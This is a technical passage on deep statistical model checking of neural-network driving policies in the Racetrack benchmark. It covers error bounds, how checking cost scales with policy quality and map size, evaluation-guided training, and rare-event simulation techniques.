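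Wald's test does not estimate p, and its answer is unreliable if p lies between 0.89 and 0.91. It still answers yes or no in that range, so a policy with p = 0.895 may pass. If this is unacceptable, the user can set the threshold θ to 0.91. A policy with p at or below 0.9 then has at most a 5% chance of passing. When a property includes a threshold and the user gives ε and δ, modes uses Wald's test by default.

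A confidence interval can answer the same question. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, by Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues, describes accepting or rejecting the claim according to which side of the interval the threshold lies on. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is undecided. This method is more informative than one that forces an answer, but it usually takes more runs.

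### Guarantees for a whole map

Each of these guarantees applies to only one initial state. A heat map needs a separate analysis for every cell, and modes accepts only one initial state per analysis. Its developers argue that built-in support for several would defeat the scalability of statistical model checking.

On the Racetrack map with 24,750 cells, 95% confidence per cell means that on average up to 5% of the estimates, or about 1,240, may be off by more than 0.01. Some cells are walls that need no estimate, so the actual limit is lower. With the margin of 2.7 standard deviations, the probability of an error that large is about 0.7%, which would mean roughly 160 cells.

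To cover all the cells jointly, one can divide δ by their number, m. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities (the union bound), so the total stays below δ. The Okamoto formula becomes

n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For m = 24,750 this gives 69,028 runs per cell, 3.7 times as many as for a single cell, and 1.7 billion runs in total. The number per cell grows slowly because m appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling the number of cells adds about 3,500 runs to each. In the worst case, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 56,500 runs per cell for the same guarantee. Chen's rule would need only about 14,800 for a cell with an estimate of 0.95, but the published calculations of its coverage do not include error probabilities this small.

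Another option is to keep the number of runs and accept a larger error. With 18,445 runs for every cell, the same formula gives a joint error bound of 0.019. There is then a 95% chance that no estimate is off by more than two percentage points, though many may be off by more than one. That is precise enough for a heat map whose colours stand for broad ranges of probability.

Joint confidence matters most when someone picks out the cell with the lowest estimate. Suppose 1,000 cells all have a true goal probability of 0.95 and each gets 3,944 runs. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 0.939 because of sampling error alone, so an engineer who retrains the network for that cell would be responding to a difference that doesn't exist.

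Rechecking only the suspicious cells takes fewer runs than making 69,028 runs in every cell. For the 20 cells with the lowest estimates, a joint guarantee with ε = 0.01 requires 33,424 new runs per cell, or about 670,000 in total. The runs must be new because the old ones were used to select these cells.

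## How the quality of the policy changes the cost

With an adaptive stopping rule, the number of runs depends on how often the policy succeeds. The length of each run also depends on how well the policy drives. One policy can therefore take many times longer to check than another on the same map. These differences can also distort comparisons between maps of different sizes.

### Why mediocre policies take longest

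Chen's rule needs the most runs when the goal probability p is close to 0.5. Poor policies also tend to crash early, which ends the run. Suppose a run takes 30 steps if it reaches the goal and 8 if it crashes. The average run then takes 30p + 8(1 − p) steps. The total number of steps for one start state is this average multiplied by the number of runs Chen's rule needs with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

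| Goal probability | Runs | Average steps per run | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1,915 | 8.4 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 18,442 | 19.0 | 350,000 |
| 0.63 | 17,323 | 21.9 | 379,000 |
| 0.98 | 1,915 | 29.6 | 57,000 |

The policies at p = 0.02 and p = 0.98 need the same number of runs, but the better one, at 0.98, takes 3.5 times as many steps because it survives longer. For the same reason, checking takes the most steps at about p = 0.63 rather than at p = 0.5.

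A bad policy is quick to check only if it makes the vehicle crash. If the vehicle instead circles until the 10,000-step limit in every run, Chen's rule still stops after 489 runs, but those runs take 4.9 million steps, about 13 times the highest total in the table.

### Networks from different stages of training

Klauck measured this effect by saving networks at several points during training and checking each one from every cell of the Barto-big map. A map with scaling factor N replaces each cell of the original with N × N smaller ones. The networks for the original map (N = 1) had trained for 5,000 to 25,000 episodes. Training takes longer at N = 2, so Klauck continued to 45,000 episodes there.

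In both cases the average time per cell rose and then fell, staying between roughly 5 and 35 seconds. Klauck calls this an easy-hard-easy pattern and found it at other scaling factors too. Networks with little training almost always crash, and do so quickly, while well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal. Starting from the same cell, a partly trained network may crash in one run and reach the goal in the next, so the checker needs many more runs.

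Another part of the study allows a rough estimate of how much of the difference in time comes from the number of runs and how much from their length. Klauck compared good policies with bad ones that earned 20% of the best training return, using five policies of each quality at every map size. The highest averages per cell were roughly 5,000 runs and 140 seconds for the good policies, and 1,250 runs and 15 seconds for the bad ones. The good policies thus took up to nine times as long, with a factor of four from the number of runs and a little over two from the time per run. These factors are approximate because the highest run count and the longest time may belong to different policies or map sizes.

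Under the bad policies, the outcome from most cells must have been nearly certain, because the average was 1,250 runs and Chen's rule requires about that many at a goal probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

Middle-quality policies fit the pattern less well. One would expect them to be the hardest to check, yet their highest averages were about 2,500 runs and 100 seconds, both lower than for the good policies. Klauck describes the effort as roughly similar to that for good policies, but more varied, and concludes that the hard range is narrow and only loosely related to training return. It is also unclear how good these policies were, because the dissertation defines middle quality as 50% of the best return in the text but 70% in a caption.

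The rise and fall in the time per cell depends partly on the stopping rule. The current default in modes makes 9,701 runs at these settings, whatever the policy does. With that default, only the length of the runs would affect the time, which would probably rise as the network learned to survive longer, without the sharp fall at the end.

### A good and a bad policy on the same map

Differences in checking time within a single map can be larger than those between averages. At N = 3, where the map has 90 × 99 cells, Klauck compared a good and a bad network trained for the same number of episodes but with different hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate). For each cell, Klauck divided the time needed to check the bad network by the time needed to check the good one.

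Near the start line, the bad network crashes often and early, so checking it is much faster than checking the good one. In the first bend, its outcomes become uncertain, and some cells take more than ten times as long to check as they do for the good network. The number of runs alone could explain such a ratio. If the good network succeeds with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.5, Chen's rule requires 1,210 runs for the good network and 18,442 for the bad one, about 15 times as many.

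The gap in checking time between the two networks narrows towards the goal and widens again in the last bend, where the bad network often fails. Its goal probability is very low in some cells of that bend, which should make it as easy to check there as near the start. It still takes longer to check than the good network, because the good network needs very little time this close to the goal. Ratios between such short times are also sensitive to small disturbances.

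### A controller written by hand

Checking a neural network does not necessarily take more runs than checking conventional software. Klauck tested this with a hand-coded controller that steers towards the nearest goal cell, accelerates when that seems safe, and tries to keep the vehicle slow enough to stop before it hits a wall. If a wall blocks the straight line to the goal, the controller eventually stops in front of it, then moves along it until it can make progress again.

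The hand-coded controller needed more runs than the network. Its goal probability was only moderately lower in large parts of the three maps, but clearly lower near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big. Klauck attributes this to the controller driving very close to walls, while the networks had learned to keep a safe distance in case an acceleration failed.

The controller's stopping distance also assumes that the brakes work. As in the earlier braking example, a vehicle with no room to spare needs every braking action to succeed. From speed 2 it must brake twice, and the probability that both actions succeed is 64%. With outcomes this uncertain, Chen's rule requires about 17,000 runs.

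The result applies to one controller, and a more cautious controller might be easier to check than the network. But the result shows that the number of runs depends on how the vehicle behaves, whatever kind of program controls it.

### Matching policies before comparing sizes

Suppose someone checks a network with goal probability 0.99 on a small map and one with 0.9 on a large map. The number of runs rises from 1,210 to 7,031 entirely because of the difference between the networks, but the increase could be mistaken for an effect of model size. Measuring the effect of size requires comparing policies of similar quality.

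Even carefully matched policies differ, because training is partly random and two networks with the same average performance can do badly in different states. Klauck therefore trained five networks for each scaling factor and reported the minimum, average and maximum cost. If the average cost rises by 20% between two sizes while costs at each size vary by a factor of two, five networks per size are too few to show that size caused the increase.

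Training return is convenient for matching because it takes no extra computation, but it is a weak predictor of how much computation a check needs. One likely reason is that return averages over start cells, while the number of runs depends on how uncertain the outcome is from each cell. For example, with an average goal probability of 0.5, a policy that succeeds half the time from every cell needs 18,442 runs per cell, while one that always succeeds from half the cells and never from the rest needs 489.

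Return can also rise while a policy gets worse in some areas. On Barto-big, Klauck compared a network after 70,000 training episodes with one after 90,000, when the return was highest. The return and the overall goal probability had both risen slightly, but the goal probability in an area near the start had dropped below 0.25. Someone choosing between the two by return would have picked the network with the new weakness. This area may well be the one where Klauck found a network circling or stopping, in which case its cells would also have been among the slowest to check.

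Klauck matched policies using both their return and a DSMC analysis, which is safer than using the return alone. Reporting the number of runs, the average number of steps and the time per step separately also helps readers see whether a check was slow because of an uncertain policy, long runs or slow software.

### Running the checks during training

If more training can make part of the map worse, it makes sense to check the network before training ends. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the method mentioned earlier, first published in 2021, which uses such checks to direct further training.

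On Racetrack, training begins with 10,000 ordinary episodes. DSMC then estimates the goal probability or the expected return from every free cell, with the vehicle starting at rest, and the next 10,000 episodes concentrate on the cells where the policy does poorly. This cycle of evaluation and training runs ten times, for a total of 110,000 training episodes.

One variant changes where episodes start. If E is a cell's estimated goal probability, the cell gets the weight

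w = 1 − E + 0.2,

and the chance of starting there is w divided by the sum of all the weights. A cell with E = 0.15 has weight 1.05 and one with E = 0.95 has weight 0.25, so training starts about four times as often in the weak cell. Without the added 0.2, it would start there 17 times as often. The extra term keeps some training in the good cells, because a network that stops practising a part of the task can forget it.

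The other variant does not change the start cells. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and repeatedly learns from samples of them. This variant samples a step more often if its episode began in a weak cell, so it only works with training algorithms that have a replay buffer.

The evaluation stages use ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, for which the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell, 25 times fewer than at ε = 0.01. That precision is enough because an error of 0.05 in E changes the weight by only 0.05. Barto-big has at most 990 free cells, so ten stages could still take up to 7.3 million runs, 66 times the number of training episodes. Chen's rule would reduce this, down to 96 runs in cells where every run ends the same way, but it saves the fewest runs while the network is half-trained. A simulated run takes less computation than a training episode of the same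 length because it doesn't update the network.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares the methods at an equal number of training episodes, so it does not count these extra runs. Compared with ordinary deep Q-learning, the evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return between cells by up to about 40%. They raised the average goal probability on two difficult maps, Maze and River, but not on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout.

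Results with other training algorithms were mixed. An actor-critic method, which trains a second network to estimate the value of the policy's choices, could not find the goal from most of the Maze map, and evaluation stages only partly helped. In MiniGrid, a benchmark where an agent must avoid moving obstacles, changing the start cells lowered the average goal probability slightly with one algorithm, while changing the replay sampling raised it. The paper reports the best of several training attempts, so a typical attempt may gain less.

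Both variants need a wide range of start states, so they do not suit tasks where every episode begins on the start line. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) address this by storing states the agent has visited and restarting some episodes from them. Before each evaluation, the method cuts this archive to a fixed size so that the computation per stage does not grow as the agent explores.

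The newer method also prioritizes states where the network has more room to improve, rather than those where it fails most often. It estimates this room as the difference between the current result and the best one seen so far from similar states. For example, a state where the network succeeds with probability 0.8 and the best result so far is 1 gets more training than one where it succeeds with probability 0.5 and the best result so far is 0.55. This keeps training from concentrating on places where the slippery road makes failure unavoidable.

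On one Racetrack map, the network trained this way reached the goal from the start line with probability 0.74. Ordinary deep Q-learning achieved 0.50, and Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from visited states, achieved 0.65. At ε = 0.01, Chen's rule would require about 14,400 runs for the best of these networks and 18,442 for the worst. On a map this hard, even a clear improvement in driving reduces the number of runs by only about a fifth.

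## Measured cost across model sizes

Klauck ran DSMC checks on the same racetrack at five sizes, the largest of which gives an MDP with almost 150 million states. The average time to check one start cell grew linearly with the scaling factor N, and the number of runs barely grew. Gros et al. report the same study in the journal article *Analyzing neural network behavior*, with a few details that differ from Klauck's dissertation.

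### One track at five sizes

All five maps have the shape of Barto-big and range from 30 × 33 cells at N = 1 to 150 × 165 at N = 5. Klauck used five separately trained networks of similar quality for each size and checked each network from every free cell, with the vehicle at rest. The settings were the usual ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and limit of 10,000 steps per run.

The checks ran on five virtual machines, each with eight processors and 16 GB of memory. According to the dissertation, the whole scalability study, including the checks at different stages of training, took 114,129 processing hours. These are probably hours of single processors, which would have kept all 40 busy for about 119 days. If they were hours of whole machines, the five machines would have needed about 2.6 years.

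The journal article gives 158,377 processing hours, 39% more. Neither text explains the difference, but the later article mentions an extra experiment. Gros et al. repeated checks with the same network to see how much the results varied. The differences were negligible and mostly due to the machines, so the variation between networks in the main study is not just measurement noise.

The article also defines middle-quality policies as those earning 50% of the best training return. The dissertation gives two figures, 50% and 70%. The first is more likely to be right because it matches the article, but the middle-quality results are hard to interpret either way.

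The slipperiness of the road matters more for the running time. The dissertation gives a failure rate of 10% for the scaling study, but the article gives 20% as its general setting and doesn't mention a change, so readers of the article could easily assume the wrong value. At 20%, the same checks would probably have taken longer. For example, if the extra failures lowered a policy's goal probability from 0.98 to 0.95, Chen's rule would need 3,944 runs per cell instead of 1,915.

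### The measured values

Klauck shows the results only as curves, so the table gives approximate maxima read from the top of each plotted scale. These maxima are for the most demanding of the five networks, presumably on the largest map in most cases.

| Policies | Runs per start cell | Time per start cell | Time for the whole map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 5,000 | 140 s | 500 hours |
| Middle | 2,500 | 100 s | 300 hours |
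| Bad (20% of best return) | 1,250 | 15 s | 50 hours |

The runs and times per cell are averages over all the start cells on a map, so a single cell can take much longer.

The time for the whole map should equal the time per cell multiplied by the number of free cells, which gives a way to check these readings against each other. The TraceVis data set contains 3,826 start states for Barto-big with seven different velocities, or about 547 cells per velocity, so at least 547 of the 990 cells are free. That makes about 13,700 free cells at N = 5. At 140 seconds each, they would take 533 hours, close to the 500 in the table. The same calculation gives 380 hours for the middle policies and 57 for the bad ones. The agreement is good enough for values read from a scale.

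The middle and bad policies showed similar trends as the map grew. Klauck warns against reading much into the outliers among the maxima or into small deviations at N = 5, where the driving task is hardest.

Klauck also compared checking times at individual places on the track. Between N = 1 and N = 2, the times were similar near the start line and near the goal, where checks were quick on both maps. In the middle of the track, where outcomes were less certain, the smaller map was significantly faster to check. Between N = 2 and N = 5, the results were mixed, and the larger map was quicker in some areas. Klauck attributes the biggest differences to one of the two networks driving badly there.

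### Linear in what?

Klauck concludes that the time per start cell grows linearly with map size. The plot's horizontal axis is N, the number of small cells along each side of an original cell. The number of cells grows with N², and the number of states grows even faster.

If the time per start cell is proportional to N, the time for the whole map is proportional to N³, because there are N² times as many start cells. The last two columns of this table are calculated this way, relative to N = 1, rather than measured.

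| N | Map | Cells | Time per start cell | Time for the whole map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 × 33 | 990 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 × 66 | 3,960 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 90 × 99 | 8,910 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 120 × 132 | 15,840 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 150 × 165 | 24,750 | 5 | 125 |

Doubling the resolution of a map should make a check from one start cell take about twice as long, and a complete heat map about eight times as long. The real factors may be somewhat smaller, because a straight line need not pass through zero.

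The number of states rises faster than the number of cells because a finer map also allows more velocities. A vehicle that accelerates as hard as it can along a road of a given length reaches a top speed, in cells per step, that grows with √N. Velocity has two components, so the number of possible velocities grows roughly with N, and the number of states with N³. This fits the reported sizes, since the dissertation reports millions of states already at the two smallest sizes, and 125 times one or two million is close to the 150 million at N = 5.

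Simulation from one start cell took only about 5 times as long when the model had over 100 times as many states, but for the whole map, simulation time grew about as fast as the number of states.

### Why the number of runs stayed flat

Chen's rule depends only on the outcomes of the runs, and Klauck had matched the networks for quality, so similar run counts are expected. The flat curve mainly confirms that the matching worked.

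It was less certain that networks for the larger maps could be trained to drive equally well. If training fails at some size, the number of runs can rise or fall.

The noise may matter less on finer maps. A vehicle on the N = 4 map needs about twice as many steps for the same journey, and a failed acceleration changes its velocity by a smaller share of its usual speed. More random events, each with a smaller effect, average out better, so the outcome of a run is slightly more predictable. The study did not separate this effect from differences between the networks.

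### Why each run takes longer

The number of runs is nearly constant, so the extra time must come from each run taking longer. Klauck names run length as the deciding factor, and we can use the Racetrack rules to check how much longer the runs should be.

The vehicle's speed changes by at most one cell per step at every map size. At N = 4 the cells are a quarter as long, so if each step also lasted half as long, the vehicle would have the same physical acceleration as on the original map. Scaling by 4 is therefore like keeping the same vehicle and letting the driver decide twice as often. In general, a vehicle driven as fast as possible needs about √N times as many steps as on the original map, which is only about 2.2 times as many at N = 5.

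That is less than the fivefold increase strict proportionality would produce. If the network doesn't use the higher speeds, that would explain some or all of the difference.

The cell-by-cell collision check takes more work on the N = 5 map whatever the car's speed, because a path across that map crosses five times as many cells as on the original.

Let c be the time for one decision, including the network call, and k the time to check one cell. On the straight road from the earlier example, a run takes 7 steps and crosses 28 cells at N = 1, and takes 17 steps and crosses 140 cells at N = 5:

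time at N = 1: 7c + 28k

time at N = 5: 17c + 140k

The run takes 2.4 times as long on the larger map if checking a cell takes almost no time, and five times as long if the collision check dominates the running time. When k is a tenth of c, it takes 3.2 times as long.

Five map sizes are too few to tell these cases apart. A curve that grows with √N stays within about 8% of a straight line between N = 1 and N = 5, and the networks at any one size differ by much more than that. The measurements support moderate, roughly linear growth over this range, but they don't show that it would stay linear at N = 20.

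### Do the reported call times fit?

Klauck reports 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call and calls the overhead negligible. For the good policies, dividing the maximum time of 140 seconds by the maximum of 5,000 runs gives 28 milliseconds per run, although the two maxima may belong to different networks. A run that took 28 milliseconds of processor time could make only 7 to 28 calls.

This is too few, at least at the slower end. Even at full acceleration on a straight road, a car needs 17 steps to cross 150 cells, and Barto-big has bends. The problem is worse on the small map. If the time per run is proportional to N, a run at N = 1 would take under 6 milliseconds, enough for at most five calls.

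The figures fit much better if the 140 seconds are elapsed time and modes ran simulations on all eight processors at once, which it can do. A run would then take up to 224 milliseconds of processor time, enough for 56 to 224 calls.

The total computing time supports the same conclusion. If every network at every size had been as demanding as the worst one, and whole-map times had grown as N³, the good, middle and bad policies together would have taken about 7,650 hours. If that figure is processor time, it is less than 7% of the dissertation's total of 114,129 hours. If each hour used eight processors, it comes to about 61,000 processor hours, more than half of the total.

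If this is right, the network calls in a 50-step run would take between 50 and 200 of the 224 milliseconds. Klauck measured the call times in an earlier experiment on a different computer, so the calls may have been faster in the scaling study. A new check should time network calls and simulation steps separately to show which is worth speeding up.

### Sharing the work among processors

DSMC is easy to run in parallel. Klauck notes that different processors can simulate different runs, check different start cells, or share the evaluation of the network, for example on a graphics card. The study ran DSMC in parallel on a group of multi-core machines.

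Each start cell can be checked independently, so if the 500 hours for the hardest good policy are elapsed time on one machine, five machines would finish the map in 100 hours and 100 machines would finish it in 5 hours. Setting up the network takes at most 6 milliseconds per check, which adds less than a minute and a half over all 13,700 start cells.

With enough machines, the slowest start cell determines the waiting time. A cell with a goal probability of 0.5 needs 18,442 runs, which take about 9 minutes at 28 milliseconds per run on one eight-processor machine. Splitting these runs among several machines would shorten the wait further. The developers of modes tested such setups before DSMC existed, and Hartmanns's *A Statistical Model Checker for Nondeterminism and Rare Events (Artifact)* contains the software and models from experiments on multi-core and distributed systems.

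A graphics card helps only if the simulator advances hundreds or thousands of runs together and sends their states to the card in one batch. For a network as small as the Racetrack one, sending a single state to the card takes longer than evaluating the network on that state.

### Larger networks

The study varies the size of the map but not the complexity of the network, which Klauck calls an important dimension still to be evaluated, particularly for convolutional networks that process images.

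The cost model gives a first estimate. A network with 15 inputs, two hidden layers of w neurons and nine outputs needs

15w + w² + 9w = w² + 24w

multiplications per call, which is 5,632 for w = 64. The table assumes a processor that does a billion multiplications per second, and a start state that needs 5,000 runs of 50 steps, or 250,000 calls. The third column adds a fixed overhead of 1 millisecond per call, the lower end of Klauck's range. Both times are processor time for the network calls alone.

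| Neurons per hidden layer | Multiplications per call | Time with overhead | Time without overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 5,632 | 4.2 min | 1.4 s |
| 256 | 71,680 | 4.5 min | 18 s |
| 1,024 | 1,073,152 | 8.6 min | 4.5 min |
| 4,096 | 16,875,520 | 74 min | 70 min |

Going from 64 to 256 neurons per layer hardly changes the checking time as long as the overhead remains, because the multiplications take up so little of that time. From about a thousand neurons per layer, the network starts to take up most of the time. The widest network needs 3,000 times as many multiplications as the smallest, but the check takes only about 18 times as long.

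This is much slower growth than for methods that analyse the network mathematically, where every additional ReLU doubles the number of possible activation patterns. The exact method of Gross and Spieker shares this advantage because it too only queries the policy.

For very large networks, even simulation becomes slow. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes how learned policies have grown from game-playing networks to foundation models for robots. A policy with a billion weights, each used once per decision, would take about a second per call on the processor assumed above. Simulating from a single start state would then take almost three days, and simulating from all the free cells of the N = 5 map would take more than a century. Graphics cards and batching would greatly reduce these times, but a complete heat map would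 still require a lot of computation.

Storing the network's choices would help when runs often pass through the same states, because the simulator would call the network only on the first visit to each. Memory use would grow with the number of different states visited.

A larger network may also drive better or worse than a small one, which would change the number and length of the runs. The table does not include this effect, which only an experiment could measure.

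### The missing comparison with an exact check

Klauck did not time an exact checker on the scaled maps. The study therefore shows that DSMC can handle a model with 150 million states, but not that it is faster than an exact checker on that model.

For a single start cell, simulation almost certainly takes less computation than an exact check. With 5,000 runs of 50 steps, simulation calls the network 250,000 times. An exact check may have to call it in up to 150 million states, which is 600 times as many calls. The chain would also need an estimated 27 to 46 GB at COOL-MC's rate of memory use, more than any of the study's machines had.

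For the whole map, the comparison may reverse. An exact check calls the network at most once per state, regardless of the number of start cells. Simulation must be repeated for each of the 13,700 free cells, which takes about 3.4 billion calls, 23 times the number of states. By this estimate, the exact check needs fewer network calls when there are more than about 600 start cells. A larger network would not change this threshold, since it slows each call by the same amount in both methods.

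An exact check of the largest map may well be possible on a machine with more memory, or with the disk-based technique that has handled 3.5 billion states. An attempt could start from the study's public scripts in the *Artifact for the Scalability Study of the STTT Paper* (2022), but Klauck cautions that reproducing even a fraction of the results takes a lot of time.

The study also favours enumeration by enlarging the model only through refining the map, which multiplies the number of states by a power of N, whereas adding components makes it grow exponentially. A second car on the N = 5 map would raise the number of states from 1.5 · 10⁸ to about 2 · 10¹⁶, far too many for any exact check that has to list them, while a simulation step would take perhaps twice as long. Simulation should have its greatest advantage when components are added, but the study did not test that case.

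The results also come from a single track shape, Barto-big, which has a few bends and one route to the goal. Refinement could affect training, run length and the uncertainty of the outcomes differently on a map with several routes or narrow passages. Klauck lists more general maps and larger state spaces among the next steps.

### Work since 2022

Later work has mostly extended the method to more settings and has rarely measured how the computation it needs grows with model size. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) uses statistical model checking on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an agent must avoid holes in the ice. The paper proposes simulating both the network and an expert policy and comparing their average rewards, because agreement on individual decisions can be misleading.

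Its experiment with the optimal policy uses between 1 and 100 runs. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound gives an error of up to 0.14 for 100 runs at δ = 0.05. This precision is enough to notice a large difference between two policies, and it requires less than 1% of the 18,445 runs needed for ε = 0.01. Comparing running times between this experiment and the Racetrack study would give little information about the effect of model size, because the required precision is so different.

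*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool, applies statistical model checking without needing a formal model. It works on any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the successor to OpenAI Gym, including ordinary simulation programs whose transition probabilities nobody has written down. The user can run it until the confidence interval is narrow enough, or give it a fixed budget and accept the resulting precision.

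The fixed budget suits slow simulators and large networks. If a run takes 10 seconds, one processor completes 360 runs in an hour, and the same bound then allows an error of up to 0.07 in an estimated probability. Matching the Racetrack precision would take 18,445 runs, or about 51 hours. Such an environment may have an unknown or infinite number of states, so the user has to estimate the total time from the time per run, which a few trial runs can measure.

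## When sampled runs give a weak or misleading answer

The error bound on a DSMC estimate covers only the chance variation between runs. It leaves out other sources of error, such as the behaviour of other agents, runs that never end, untested start states, and differences between the model and the real system. The estimate is also too coarse to be useful when failures are so rare that hardly any run includes one.

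### Failures too rare for plain simulation

Suppose a policy crashes in one run out of a million, and an engineer wants to estimate this probability p to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence. The standard deviation of the estimate is about √(p/n), so the engineer needs 1.96 · √(p/n) ≤ 0.1p, or

n ≥ 384/p ≈ 3.8 · 10⁸ runs.

Sampling takes about four months on one eight-processor machine, at the 28 milliseconds per run estimated for the largest Racetrack map. The error ε has to be small relative to the probability being estimated. Budde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻²⁰ for a probability around 10⁻¹⁹, whereas Klauck's ε of 0.01 is 10,000 times the crash probability in this example.

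An estimate of exactly 0 is the usual sign of this problem. If 18,445 runs contain no crash, the true probability could still be as high as 1.6 · 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.00016)¹⁸⁴⁴⁵ is about 0.05. Chen's adaptive rule gives an even weaker bound, since it stops after 489 identical results, which only shows that the crash probability is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a crash.

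Importance splitting needs far fewer runs. It divides the path to failure into levels and estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) writes the failure probability as the product of these conditional probabilities. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the simulator saves its complete state, and the next batch of runs starts from the saved states.

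For example, suppose that at each step a gust of wind pushes a car one cell towards a wall with probability 0.1, and otherwise the car steers one cell back towards its intended line. The car starts one cell from the line. A run ends safely if the car returns to the line, or in a crash if it gets seven cells away. The exact crash probability is (9 − 1)/(9⁷ − 1), or about 1.67 · 10⁻⁶.

The probability of getting one cell further out before returning to the line is 0.1 from the first cell and about 0.11 from each of the next five. Multiplying these six values gives the crash probability. Estimating it to within 10% this way takes about 19,000 runs per level, or 113,000 in total, while plain simulation needs 230 million.

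Importance sampling changes the model's probabilities to make failures common and then corrects for the change. In the example, the simulator could swap the two probabilities, so that the car moves towards the wall with probability 0.9. Eight out of nine runs then crash. Each step towards the wall is nine times as likely as in the original model, and each step back is a ninth as likely. Every crashing run has six more steps towards the wall than back, so each crash counts as 9⁻⁶ instead of 1. The estimate is 8/9 · 9⁻⁶ = 1.67 · 10⁻⁶, and about 50 runs are enough.

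That result depends on knowing how to change the probabilities. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a function I(s) that is larger for states closer to the rare event. It multiplies the probability of moving from s to s′ by I(s′)/I(s) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. No rescaling is necessary if

I(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · I(s′),

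which is the equation for the reachability probability itself. The ideal function is therefore the answer that the simulation is meant to find, and in practice one has to approximate it.

A poor approximation can produce a precise but wrong result. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the report on the 2023 QComp competition, compares several rare-event tools. DFTRES uses importance sampling, while FIG and modes use splitting. The table shows the tools' 95% intervals after 10 minutes for three properties of the same queueing model.

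| Exact value | DFTRES | FIG | modes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.23 · 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.2 ± 0.0004) · 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.0 ± 0.3) · 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.2 ± 0.2) · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 9.00 · 10⁻⁸ | (1.1 ± 0.4) · 10⁻⁸ | (8.3 ± 3) · 10⁻⁸ | (9.0 ± 0.4) · 10⁻⁸ |
| 5.64 · 10⁻¹¹ | failed | (5.8 ± 0.4) · 10⁻¹¹ | not reported |

DFTRES was by far the most precise tool on the first property. On the second, its estimate was about eight times too low, and its interval did not contain the true value. An engineer without the exact value would have had no warning of the error, so comparing two different methods is worthwhile when the result matters.

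Splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it needs useful levels between the start and the failure. On two fault-tree models, modes and FIG fell back on plain simulation because the most likely failures took only a few steps. This could also happen on Racetrack, where one or two failed braking actions may be enough for a crash. Timing can also make splitting difficult, for example when a second component has to break before the first is repaired. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) address such models.

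Importance sampling and splitting can both treat a neural network as a black box. Importance sampling could make accelerations fail more often, and splitting only has to save the vehicle's position, velocity and flags. However, it is difficult to measure how close a state is to failure. The tool modes can derive such a measure from the model and the property, but how dangerous a state is also depends on what the network does there.

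The Racetrack studies used plain runs. Testers of self-driving software have used importance sampling in traffic simulators, but there seems to be no published test of splitting in modes with a neural policy. *SCARCE* (2026) comes fairly close. It applies subset simulation, a relative of splitting, to image classifiers and language models, and learns from data how near an input is to causing a failure, but it does not simulate a policy in an MDP.

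### Other agents and the worst case

Because modes makes the other agents' choices at random, the probability it estimates can lie anywhere between the best and worst case, as Budde and colleagues note. Suppose another car can force a crash by making the right choice between two options five times in a row. Random choices cause a crash in 1 in 32 runs, or about 3%, but a hostile driver would cause one every time.

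Lightweight strategy sampling looks for such worst cases by trying many fixed strategies for the other car. Storing a strategy as a table would take too much memory, so the simulator stores only a number σ, such as a 32-bit integer. In a state s with k available actions, it combines the bits of σ and s, applies a hash function H and chooses action number

(H(σ, s) mod k) + 1.

If the hash is 1,234,567 and there are nine actions, dividing the hash by nine leaves a remainder of 1, so the simulator takes the second action. The same σ always gives the same action in the same state, and a different σ gives an unrelated strategy.

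In the example with five choices, 1 strategy in 32 always causes the crash, and a sample of 100 strategies has about a 96% chance of including at least one of these. With ten choices, only 1 in 1,024 does, and a sample of that size misses them all about 91% of the time. A sample would need about 3,070 strategies to have a 95% chance of including one.

After allowing for sampling error, the highest crash probability found this way is a lower bound on the worst case. It can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe, because the sample may have missed a worse strategy. Like the worst cells of a heat map, the strategies that look worst need new runs, because some look bad only by chance.

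*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several goals at once, such as arriving quickly and using little energy. The aim is to find the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no goal can improve without making another worse. Within a fixed number of runs, the method guarantees with the stated confidence that the trade-offs it reports are achievable, but better ones may exist.

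The table compares the method with exact tools on some of the 40 benchmark instances. The last column gives the factor by which the sampled front falls short of the best one, so 1 means they match. The ranges cover 54 combinations of algorithm and settings.

| Model | States | Exact tool | Sampling | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep sea treasure | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
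| Deep sea treasure, larger | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree, two goals | 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 2.7–11 s | unknown |
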